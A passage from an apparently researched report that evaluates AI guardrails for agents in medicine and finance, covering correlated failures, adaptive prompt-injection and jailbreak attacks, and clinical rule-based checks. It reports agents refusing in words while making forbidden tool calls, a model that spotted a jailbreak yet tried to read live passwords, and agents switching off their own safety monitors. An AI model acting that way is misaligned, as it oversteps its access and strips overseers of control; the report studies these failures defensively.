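Shared training can add to this, because models that learned from much the same text may have learned to treat the same things as normal. According to Ghanem, two checks can share training data, a base model, safety training, software tools and prompts, a method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing the vendor alters only some of these. In research on the older method, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) similarly concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would not do much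 to prevent correlated failures.

It is hard to tell how much of a correlation between failures comes from difficulty and how much from training. Yang tried to separate the two and attributed between 32% and 62% of the correlation to difficulty, depending on how difficulty was measured and whether reviews counted as catches. Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that AI systems that build, defend and test software will fail together.

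An attacker creates a third kind of overlap by searching for actions that every layer misses. Only seven of the dangerous actions in Yang's collections (1.3%) got past both the rules and the judge, but an attacker who finds one of them can use it repeatedly. A joint miss rate applies only to the mix of cases it was measured on, and an attacker can choose a different mix.

Finally, one fault can make every layer fail at once, which reliability engineers call common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. If the clinic's database holds the wrong dose, a rule that compares new doses with the record will pass a new dose that repeats the error, and so will a judge that reads the same record.

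Common causes limit how much extra layers can help. Suppose each layer misses 10% of cases, and a tenth of those misses come from a cause that makes every layer miss. Then at least 1% of cases will get past all the layers, however many the clinic adds. If ten layers failed independently, the rate would be one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower.

### The value of a correlated layer

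Correlation shrinks the gain from another layer, but unless the overlap is complete, some gain remains. If the first guardrail misses a share p₁ of dangerous cases, adding a second lowers the miss rate by

p₁ × (share of the first one's misses that the second catches)

In Yang's main test, Opus missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Haiku caught about half of those, so both models missed 5.2%. If the two models had failed independently, they would both have missed only 1.1%. The rules caught 88% of the actions Opus missed.

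Ron and colleagues found a similar pattern with their coding agents. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The groups failed on an average of 131 inputs in a million, and about two-thirds of them never failed, even though the programs' errors were clearly correlated.

A clinic can't multiply its layers' miss rates and present the result as evidence, because at very low failure rates it is almost impossible to check that the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli made this argument about separately written programs at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Supporting a claim of one miss in a thousand takes about 3,000 test cases without a miss, and one in a million takes about three million, whereas Yang had 560 cases.

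If the clinic already has an LLM judge and can add only one more layer, the evidence favours rules over a second judge, provided the rules are written for the clinic's kind of work.

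## Do guardrails that pass tests hold for agents that act?

Most published miss rates come from tests in which researchers give a guardrail a prepared set of cases and count the ones it stops. A guardrail that does well on these tests can still fail when a clinic's agent is in use, for any of three reasons: attackers can study the guardrail and try again, the agent makes tool calls as well as writing replies, and one task may take it dozens of steps.

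### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

The simplest test of a guardrail uses a fixed list of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps adjusting to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers got past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks beat eight defences against prompt injection, each more than half the time.

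The original near-zero figures may well have been accurate for the attacks tested. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that several developers had tested their defences on only a few existing attacks, and that several had tried no adaptive ones. It recommends that developers make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt known attacks to their own defence. That would help, but developers have little reason to try as hard as a real attacker would.

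Part of the gap is arithmetic, because an attacker can keep trying. If a guardrail misses each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a guardrail misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An adaptive attacker should do better, because each failure gives some information about what to try next.

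*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences this way for agents that browse the web and may meet hostile instructions in what they see on a page. It tested 11 defences on one type of agent and 10 on another, and adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Against a defence called SnapGuard, the success rate on the first type of agent rose from 15.9% with fixed attacks to 80.6% with adaptive ones.

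Adapting the attacks made little difference against most of the other defences, because fixed attacks already succeeded at least 87% of the time. The fixed test therefore identified most of the weak defences. Its results were misleading only for the few that looked good, which are the ones a buyer would choose.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) has a more encouraging result. An automated attacker spent up to 500 rounds trying to make commercial models disclose protected information. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour eventually failed. The strongest of these held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so they would have passed a test that stopped after 200 rounds.

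This is good evidence for checks outside the model, at least where the forbidden output is easy to recognise. But the attacks in a campaign like this build on one another, so we can infer less about the next attacker from one attacker's 15,000 failures than from 15,000 independent cases.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that defences last when they depend on something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from or whether different models disagree about it. CaMeL's source labels fit the first suggestion. Relying on disagreement between models looks weaker, since Yang's judges from different companies missed many of the same actions.

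Even a miss rate measured under adaptive attack should be reported with a description of the attacker. Anthropic's cascade withstood the company's bounty programme, but outside experts got past it. The guard model on Vicuna-7B did far worse against one adaptive attack than against another. A buyer should ask who attacked the guardrail, for how long, and how much they knew about it.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

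Developers mostly train language models to refuse in text and test whether they do, and many guardrails examine only text. This can miss harmful tool calls by an agent. In one test, a model was asked for confidential trial data. It replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, while calling one tool to fetch the data and another to export a document.

The example comes from the GAP benchmark, which Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, introduced in February. They count a gap when both of these hold in the same run:

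(the final reply refuses and reveals no personal data) ∧ (the agent attempted a forbidden tool call)

The experiment tested six models with simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven requests for something forbidden, most of them using a jailbreak, and two legitimate requests as controls. The models worked under three kinds of instructions: neutral ones, ones that told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and ones that encouraged it to use tools freely. Code classified each call as forbidden or not. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs and cost about $120.

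The table covers the runs with forbidden requests.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral instructions | No forbidden call, safety instructions | No forbidden call, tool-encouraging instructions | Refusal beside a forbidden call, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
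| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

Safety instructions helped all six models, but every model still produced gaps with them in place. There were 219 in total, in about 5% of those runs. Nearly half were in law, where talk of privilege and confidentiality readily triggers a refusal in words. Instructions also affect how far a refusal can be trusted. When they encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 refusals came with a forbidden call.

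An output check that reads only the reply would have passed all of these runs. But the figures may overstate the harm, because Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusal from the last message, after the tool calls had ended. A model that fetched a record and then declined to share it therefore counts as a gap. In a clinic, that would still be unauthorised access to a patient's file, but it would be less harmful than sending the file to a stranger.

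Claude's lead partly reflects how often it avoided tools. Under neutral instructions it called no tool in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek, and a run without tool calls can't contain a forbidden one. Among runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Avoiding tools may be the right response to a jailbreak, but for an operator who needs an agent to use tools, the 80% isn't evidence that Claude can tell permitted calls from forbidden ones.

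### What runtime rules changed

In a third of the runs, Cartagena and Teixeira enforced the policy with code that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Under neutral instructions, this reduced the share of runs in which an agent attempted a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in its reply. The reduction ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM.

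Enforcement had no detectable effect on how many runs contained a forbidden attempt, though an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points could have gone undetected. The design also made a deterrent effect hard to detect, because the agent learned about the rules only when they blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as containing a forbidden attempt. So an agent that gave up after its first blocked call would have scored the same as one that kept trying.

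The rules therefore stopped calls as intended, but they were not designed to change the model, so an agent under attack may still attempt forbidden calls often. If a rule has a gap like the one in the shop's refund policy, these results give no reason to think the agent will avoid using it.

A model may even rely on the guardrail. In 222 of the 254 unsafe Claude runs that Cartagena and Teixeira classified, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning before going ahead, although the classification used keywords and is only approximate. In one of these runs, the model identified the request as a jailbreak, then tried to read four live passwords and keys on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The rules blocked the calls, which would otherwise have gone through. Safety training and guardrails may therefore not work as two separate protections, because a model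 may be less cautious when it assumes that guardrails are in place.

### Requests that a model refuses only in chat

The GAP benchmark compares words and actions within one run. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, asked in October whether a model that refuses a request in chat will also refuse it when it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts on finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. Each set put the same request to the model in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that pressed it to comply. Their main measure is

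unsafe calls on requests refused in chat ÷ all requests refused in chat

This figure excludes requests that the model would have accepted anyway, so it measures only refusals that failed to carry over. The middle column below averages over neutral, safety and tool-encouraging instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call with tools | The same, with safety instructions |
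|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely as Llama's to fail to carry over. A buyer who compared only their chat refusals would have seen almost no difference. Command R's low figure has the same weakness as Claude's high one, since the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

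Added pressure made a clear difference only for Qwen and Mistral, so most of the problem was already there with ordinary wording. It is less clear that the tools caused it, because the versions with tools also named specific tools, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from that of the changed wording. All five models are open, and the researchers examined a single proposed call without running it.

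They also looked inside the models for a cause. For each one, they computed the average activations on harmful and on harmless chat requests:

r = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

They scaled r to length one and scored each prompt by r · a, which measures how far its activations a point in that direction. Prompts with high scores tended to be refused, although removing the direction reduced refusals in only three of the five models. When tools were available, the score fell in four of the five. In every model, a lower score predicted an unsafe tool call. When one safe run and one unsafe run were chosen at random, the unsafe run had the lower score 76% to 86% of the time.

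Restoring the score to its chat level reversed between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, but mostly because the model then made no call. The score is therefore more useful for detecting unsafe calls than for making the agent act well. Anthropic's probe also reads activations, but it is trained to detect harmful content rather than refusal. If tools shift activations this much, developers who set a probe's threshold on chat will need to retest it with tools switched on.

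### Jailbreak scores as a guide to rule-keeping

Many operators write their rules into the model's instructions. These rules are not guardrails in the sense used here, because nothing outside the model enforces them, but an operator who relies on them needs to know which models will follow them. A model's good record against jailbreaks may not be a reliable guide.

In *ASTRA*, Hazan, Mathov and colleagues (2025) at the software company Intuit tested whether models that do well on chat safety tests also block attacks when they run agents. They built ten simulated agents, including a printer manager, a travel agent and a delivery drone, with 37 tools and 53 rules between them, such as a limit on how far a robot may extend its arm. They tested 13 small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and made 140 attempts on each to get the agents to misbehave. They compared the share of attempts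 each model blocked with its scores on two chat tests, one for resisting general jailbreaks and one for keeping an operator's own rules.

Models that kept to their rules in chat also tended to do so as agents (a correlation of 0.67), while models that resisted jailbreaks tended to keep to their rules less well as agents (−0.38). Hazan and colleagues suggest that the qualities behind jailbreak resistance and rule-keeping as an agent might even conflict. That interpretation depends heavily on the three Llama models, which blocked 92% to 98% of general jailbreaks but only 35% to 54% of the attacks on their agents. Among the other ten models, the published scores on these two measures have a correlation of about +0.65.

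So the study gives little reason to think that resisting jailbreaks makes a model worse at keeping rules, but it does show that a model can resist jailbreaks and still fail as an agent. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters blocked 98% of the jailbreaks but only 40% of the attacks on its agents. Some of the failures were the agent's own mistakes rather than cases of giving in to an attacker, since Hazan and colleagues counted a call to a nonexistent tool as a violation. The difference hardly matters to an operator, because a confused agent can also do damage.

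### Judging a step or a whole task

As the spa booking showed, a guardrail may need a task's history to judge a single tool call. The full record of a task is called its trajectory:

request, available tools, (action 1, result 1), (action 2, result 2), …, (last action, last result)

A trajectory guardrail reads the full record of an agent's task after the task is over. Any harm has already happened by then, so it is useful mainly for audits. A step guardrail checks each action before the agent carries it out, using the request and the record so far. It can prevent harm, but it has to assess the action without evidence of what the agent will do later.

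A guardrail that judges an agent's complete trajectories well won't necessarily judge single steps well. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of guardrails on both tasks. One of them, AgentDoG, judged 74% of complete trajectories correctly but only 53% of single steps, while the general model it was built on judged 79% of the steps correctly. This may be because AgentDoG flags too many safe cases. In a separate analysis, it recognised almost every unsafe case but passed only about a quarter of the safe ones.

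StepGuard, their own guardrail, is a model with 4 billion parameters that can do both jobs. To train it, they generated sets of artificial tasks that share a history up to one risky moment. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it declines, and in a third it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. A separate harmless task uses the same tools and is meant to keep the guardrail from learning that, say, every bank transfer is dangerous. Later in training, they gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately.

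In August they reported that having StepGuard check each of an agent's calls reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer test of the same kind. The average rate of successful attacks fell by 77.3%, from about 23% to 5%, while completion of harmless tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points on average.

The third test, AgentHarm, measures whether the agent itself will carry out harmful requests. The guardrail cut the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.9% to 52.8%, a drop of about a quarter. No other guardrail in the comparison did clearly better on this test.

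The averages also hide that, with StepGuard, 1.2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn. A company that tested only on AgentDojo would therefore expect far fewer successful attacks than one that tested on AgentDyn. Zheng and colleagues list adaptive attackers and longer tasks among the conditions they did not cover. Given what happened to the twelve defences in 2025, a rate of 1.2% on known attacks justifies testing StepGuard further but not yet relying on it.

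Persistence makes a model useful on hard problems, but it also gives the model more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model for long-running work, during which the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

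### When a miss does harm

An attack that a guardrail misses doesn't always lead to harm, since the agent may still refuse or fail to carry it out. In October, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both misses and harm in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, giving it 300 harmless tasks and 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that could start a fire, under five published kinds of jailbreak. The miss rate is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervened, and the harm rate is the share in which the dangerous outcome happened in the simulator.

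The table shows four of the guardrails with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions. Llama Guard and EMBGuard, both learned guardrails, checked the text of the plan before the robot moved. AgentSpec and RoboSafe checked each action.

| Guardrail | Miss rate | Harm rate | False alarm rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
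| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

A fifth guardrail, RoboGuard, had a miss rate of 82%, slightly worse than AgentSpec's, but its harm rate was lower, at only 24%, so ranking the two by miss rate would favor the more dangerous one. When RoboGuard finds a violation, it has the robot make a new plan. It intervened in about 18% of attacks, yet the harm rate was 24 points lower than with no guardrail. Even if every intervention had prevented harm, that would explain only about 18 points of the drop, so some of the benefit must have come in runs that the benchmark counts as misses.

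A low harm rate can also be partly due to the agent's lack of skill. Without a guardrail, the robot completed only about 65% of its harmless tasks, and some attacks probably failed because it was just as bad at carrying out harmful ones. With a better planning model, more of those attacks could cause accidents. An operator who upgrades the agent should therefore measure the harm rate again, even if the guardrail hasn't changed.

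RoboSafe had by far the lowest harm rate, but it stopped 93% of attacks and 91% of harmless instructions, so it hardly distinguished between them. AgentSpec had stopped every dangerous instruction in its developers' own household test, but in this test more than a third of the attacks did harm. The two tests had different setups, and the developers had written AgentSpec's rules for the hazards in their own test.

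Adding the robot's camera image to the text input raised the miss rates of Llama Guard and EMBGuard by 14 to 31 points, though it lowered their false alarm rates. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen makes a dangerous instruction look safer.

Two of the five kinds of jailbreak used automated searches, but the searches targeted planning models, not the guardrails. An attacker who knows which guardrail is in place may therefore get past it more often than these miss rates indicate.

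An agent that writes and runs code may be able to alter its own guardrail, which the simulated robot could not do because it was limited to household tasks. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had switched off or weakened their own safeguards during routine coding work, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* and TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*. An agent must therefore not be able to change its guardrail. For the clinic, this means running the checks under a separate account and giving the agent no permission to change the checks' code, settings or logs.

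## Do guardrails catch the errors that matter in medicine and finance?

A guardrail against forbidden content can't detect a wrong dose, because "take 10 mg once a day" is correct for one patient and dangerous for another. It also misses an answer that omits a warning, or a recommendation of a volatile fund to a client who will need the money soon, because neither contains forbidden words.

These are domain errors, which people can recognise only if they know the field and the particular case. A policy violation is an action the operator has forbidden in advance, such as revealing another patient's records. A rule like the clinic's dose check turns a domain error into a policy violation, but only if somebody foresaw the error.

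Developers noticed early that general filters don't cover errors specific to a field. Gangavarapu (2024) noted in *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* that tools such as Llama Guard are useful against toxic content but don't fully meet medicine's need for accuracy. Gangavarapu proposed also checking the drug names in an answer against a medical database. This check would catch an invented drug, but not a real one that is wrong for the patient.

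### General filters on financial questions

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg measured how well general-purpose guardrails work in finance. They used material from four red-team exercises, in which people with backgrounds in security, AI and finance attacked systems that answer financial questions. Annotators labelled 5,898 of 10,400 questions and 772 of 7,340 answers as unsafe, using categories that included leaking confidential information, recommending trades and helping someone manipulate a market.

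The researchers ran each guardrail first with its own definition of unsafe content, then with a prompt that added the financial categories. They also ran each guardrail on 649 ordinary business questions, none of which it should have flagged.

| Guardrail | Unsafe questions missed, own definition | Unsafe questions missed, financial categories added | Unsafe answers missed, financial categories added | False alarm rate, financial categories added |
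|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 93% | 98% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 77% | 87% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 83% | 78% | 88% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 90% | 65% | 75% | 32.8% |

With their own definitions, the guardrails flagged at most 0.5% of the ordinary questions but missed 88% to 99% of the unsafe answers. Adding the financial categories greatly changed the results only for ShieldGemma. It then caught 73% of the questions that sought financial advice or help with a transaction, such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks the US stock market). But it also flagged a third of the ordinary questions, which would make it unusable at most firms. No guardrail in either setup caught a question about how to keep a breach of environmental and social standards out of a quarterly disclosure.

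The overall figures are a little unfair to the guardrails, because the largest category was jailbreaks and prompt injections, for which Llama Guard's developers offer a separate tool. But the guardrails also did badly on content they were built to detect, such as violence, weapons and drugs. Gehrmann and colleagues compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a guardrail misses unsafe text or flags safe text. The developers of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and AEGIS had reported scores of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76 on their own tests. In the financial material, the guardrails scored 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58 on the content they were built to detect. A hospital or bank therefore can't rely on a guardrail's published score, even for the categories it officially covers.

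A general filter can also block legitimate work. An analyst researching a company may need to ask whether it has used child labour, and a filter for the general public might treat the question as harmful.

A guardrail trained on financial rules might do much better on this test, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that it could recognise bad advice. The test covers whether a system gives advice at all, and Gehrmann and colleagues deliberately left the quality of answers out of their categories. That scope suits a data vendor whose product shouldn't recommend trades, but an investment adviser's agent has to recommend them. In the United States, the adviser may also have a legal duty to serve the client's best interest. Whether the volatile fund suits a client depends on her savings, her debts and her plans for next spring. To catch an unsuitable recommendation, a guardrail would need that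 information and the ability to judge it well.

### Fifteen rules for clinical answers

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a guardrail designed for medicine that consists of 15 fixed rules, with no trained components. The model must fill in a form called a safety card with each answer. The card records the type of answer, on a scale that ends with treatment recommendations and diagnoses. It also records the model's stated confidence, any information it lacks, the tools it used and the patient they concerned.

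Code checks the answer and the card in five stages:

- **Format:** the card must be complete and machine-readable.
- **Authority:** an answer to a patient must not recommend treatment or give a diagnosis. The code also searches for doses and prescribing language in answers that the model has labelled as general education.
- **Completeness:** the model may not recommend treatment while listing necessary information as missing, and it must usually escalate when its stated confidence is low.
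- **Tools:** the patient identifier in a tool call must match the patient in the session.
- **Consistency:** when the same case appears with some information removed, the answer must not become more specific.

If an answer breaks a rule, the code normally sends the model a description of what to fix and allows up to two attempts. If those fail, the code escalates the case. It immediately blocks a tool call for the wrong patient, without allowing another attempt.

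Wu and colleagues compared deploying the guardrail with and without a handoff to a clinician. With a handoff, a clinician is supposed to take over any case the code blocks or escalates. In the experiment no clinician did so, and the user received a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider." Without a handoff, the user receives the model's answer even if it still breaks a rule.

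Wu and colleagues tested five models on two sets of 200 cases, one synthetic and one built from hospital records. The synthetic set covered eight kinds of harm, including emergencies treated as minor complaints, drug errors and overconfidence. The table shows results on the synthetic set for the version they recommend, which adds instructions for repairing malformed cards.

| Model | Rule-breaking answers, no guardrail | Rule-breaking answers reaching the user, with handoff | Rule-breaking answers reaching the user, no handoff | Model's answers delivered, with handoff |
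|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

The set built from hospital records gave similar results. With a handoff, at most 4% of answers broke a rule and reached the user, for every model, set of cases and version of the guardrail tested. But Qwen's users would have received a fixed message almost half the time, and such a message can hardly break a rule. Qwen's low rate therefore depends on having enough clinicians to handle those cases.

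Without a handoff, the remaining risk depended mainly on the model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how often each model could repair its answers. Between 75% and 96% of repairs succeeded for Claude, Gemma and Llama, but fewer than 10% did for Qwen, which often produced malformed safety cards that the repair step could not use.

Llama doesn't fit this explanation, because it repaired its answers well but still had a remaining rate of 35%. This is probably because the code blocked 34.5% of its answers. Under these rules, only a mismatched patient identifier triggers a block, and the code never asks the model to repair that error, so it doesn't affect the repair rate. A hospital therefore needs to know both which rules its model breaks and how well the model responds to correction.

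The largest test used Llama 70B on 2,935 scenarios from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites. Without the guardrail, 24.9% of answers broke a rule. With it, rule-breaking answers reached the user 0.0% of the time with a handoff and 2.4% of the time without one, and 98% of the model's answers were good enough under the rules to deliver.

Those rates count violations of the guardrail's own rules. To check whether the answers were medically sound, Wu and colleagues asked an emergency physician who didn't know the guardrail's verdicts to review 50 results from the same test. The physician rated 5 of the 30 delivered answers as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. The errors included misread laboratory results, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug.

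The physician judged 17% of the 30 delivered answers potentially harmful, in a test where the automated measure of harm was 0.0%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 34%, and other physicians might have disagreed with this one. But if the 30 answers were typical, even the low end would mean about 200 potentially harmful answers among the roughly 2,900 that the guardrail let through.

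The safety card helps explain the difference. A model that misreads a laboratory result won't list it as missing, and it may report high confidence. The completeness rules can catch a model that acts despite reporting missing information or low confidence, but they are unlikely to catch an error when the model reports neither.

The physician rated none of the 20 intercepted cases as harmful, but found that all of them lacked critical information. The only answer given in each case was the fixed message. In practice, such a message is safe only if the patient reaches a clinician in time.

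Another test shows even more clearly that answers can follow the rules and still be poor. On 1,000 difficult cases from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, Llama 8B broke the rules in 87% of its answers. With the guardrail and a handoff, the rate fell to 0.0%, but only 9.8% of the model's answers got through. Fine-tuning the model raised that share to 64.3%. Yet quality scores in these tests ranged from only 0.02 to 0.07 out of a maximum of 1. Wu and colleagues reasonably attribute the low scores to the small model, but a hospital that looked only at the 0.0% violation rate would not have known about them.

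### Structuring the model's reasoning

Designers can also try to prevent domain errors by controlling how the model reaches its answer. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The framework's first component summarises the patient's record. The second leads the model through four diagnostic steps that specialists derived from clinical guidelines. The third makes the model choose between a clot-dissolving drug, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical treatment, and a finding that the patient has a different condition.

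The last component works like a rule-based guardrail because it limits the model to four treatments. But choosing the wrong one can leave the patient disabled or dead, so most of the benefit has to come from better reasoning.

Averaged across the models, the share of cases with invented information fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an important omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. Treatment choices also improved. For example, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72.4% to 82.5% on the combined cases. No filter in the studies above showed gains in clinical accuracy this large, but about one case in five still contained invented information.

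Yan and colleagues also tested whether the system helped doctors. Twelve physicians assessed new patients' cases, and whether they saw the output of the best-performing model, DeepSeek-R1, was decided at random. Their treatment decisions agreed with those of a multidisciplinary team in 88.6% of cases with the output and 73.1% without it. Junior doctors and those who didn't specialise in stroke gained most. This test compared AI support with no AI support, so it doesn't show how much the structured steps contributed.

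### An agent that withholds its advice

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) adapted AMIE, an experimental system for medical conversations. Their version, g-AMIE, asks about the patient's symptoms and history but may not give her a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to her case. A physician reviews its proposals later.

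The system has three main parts. A dialogue agent questions the patient, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to distinguish between them. A separate guardrail agent checks each reply for individual advice, using a prompt that defines such advice and gives many examples. If it finds any, it revises the reply up to three times. After the conversation, a third agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. The physician can edit both, then send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

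In one test conversation, a patient actor asked whether her symptoms could be something serious like cancer. The agent acknowledged her worry and told her it couldn't give a diagnosis at that point.

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians working under the same restriction: a group of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Patient actors played 60 scenarios with each group by text. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had produced them, and independent physicians rated the results.

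| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing physician, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favourable rating of overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The restriction on advice worked fairly well. Raters found possible advice in 10% of g-AMIE's consultations and definite advice in none. But it is hard to decide what counts as advice. Three people who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations agreed on only 80% of them. One borderline case was a remark to a patient that a more detailed log of her blood pressure would be helpful.

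Withholding advice prevents the agent from giving a patient a wrong diagnosis directly, but it doesn't correct the diagnosis in the note. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Another note didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. The reviewing physicians had to catch mistakes like these.

The reviewers corrected many invented details, but their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When the draft came from a human clinician, edits improved the diagnosis in 10 to 12 scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this may partly be regression to the mean, since a good draft has more room to get worse. They also note that reviewers and raters may have had different purposes, such as billing or communication with the patient. Even so, the raters judged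 that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

These results don't show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians in ordinary practice. The clinicians had no training in consulting by text while withholding their opinion, which physicians in particular are not used to doing. The patients were actors, and Google's parent company funded the study. The comparison also didn't include AMIE without its guardrail agent, so the guardrail may not have contributed to the high diagnostic scores.

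### Real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with patients after earlier tests with actors. From April to November 2025, AMIE talked to 100 adults before their urgent care appointments at a Boston hospital's primary care clinic. A physician watched every conversation live and was ready to stop it if, for example, it might cause clinical harm. No physician needed to stop a conversation.

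This result is encouraging but limited. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. AMIE could also have made errors without being stopped, because the supervising physician spoke with each patient afterwards to correct any.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, recorded eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. Blinded raters found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between its treatment plans and those of the clinic's doctors, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. A content filter would not flag an impractical plan, though a patient who can't follow it may go untreated.

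The Boston study tested live supervision. It did not test g-AMIE's restriction, because AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, to discuss with their doctor. The patients also saw a doctor within days, which patients using an unsupervised agent might not do.

Google's more recent work again uses actors as patients. In a pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE with sound and video scored 97.5% for reasoning and diagnosis under automated scoring, but only 70.4% for observing and examining the patient. Doctors scored 76.2% and 55.0%, respectively. A guardrail that reads only the record cannot check an examination finding that was never recorded.

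### When the trusted document is wrong

Many designers try to prevent domain errors by having the agent answer from approved documents and a guardrail check the answer against them. This can catch an invented dose, but if the approved guideline contains a wrong dose, both the agent and the guardrail will miss it, as with the error in the clinic's database.

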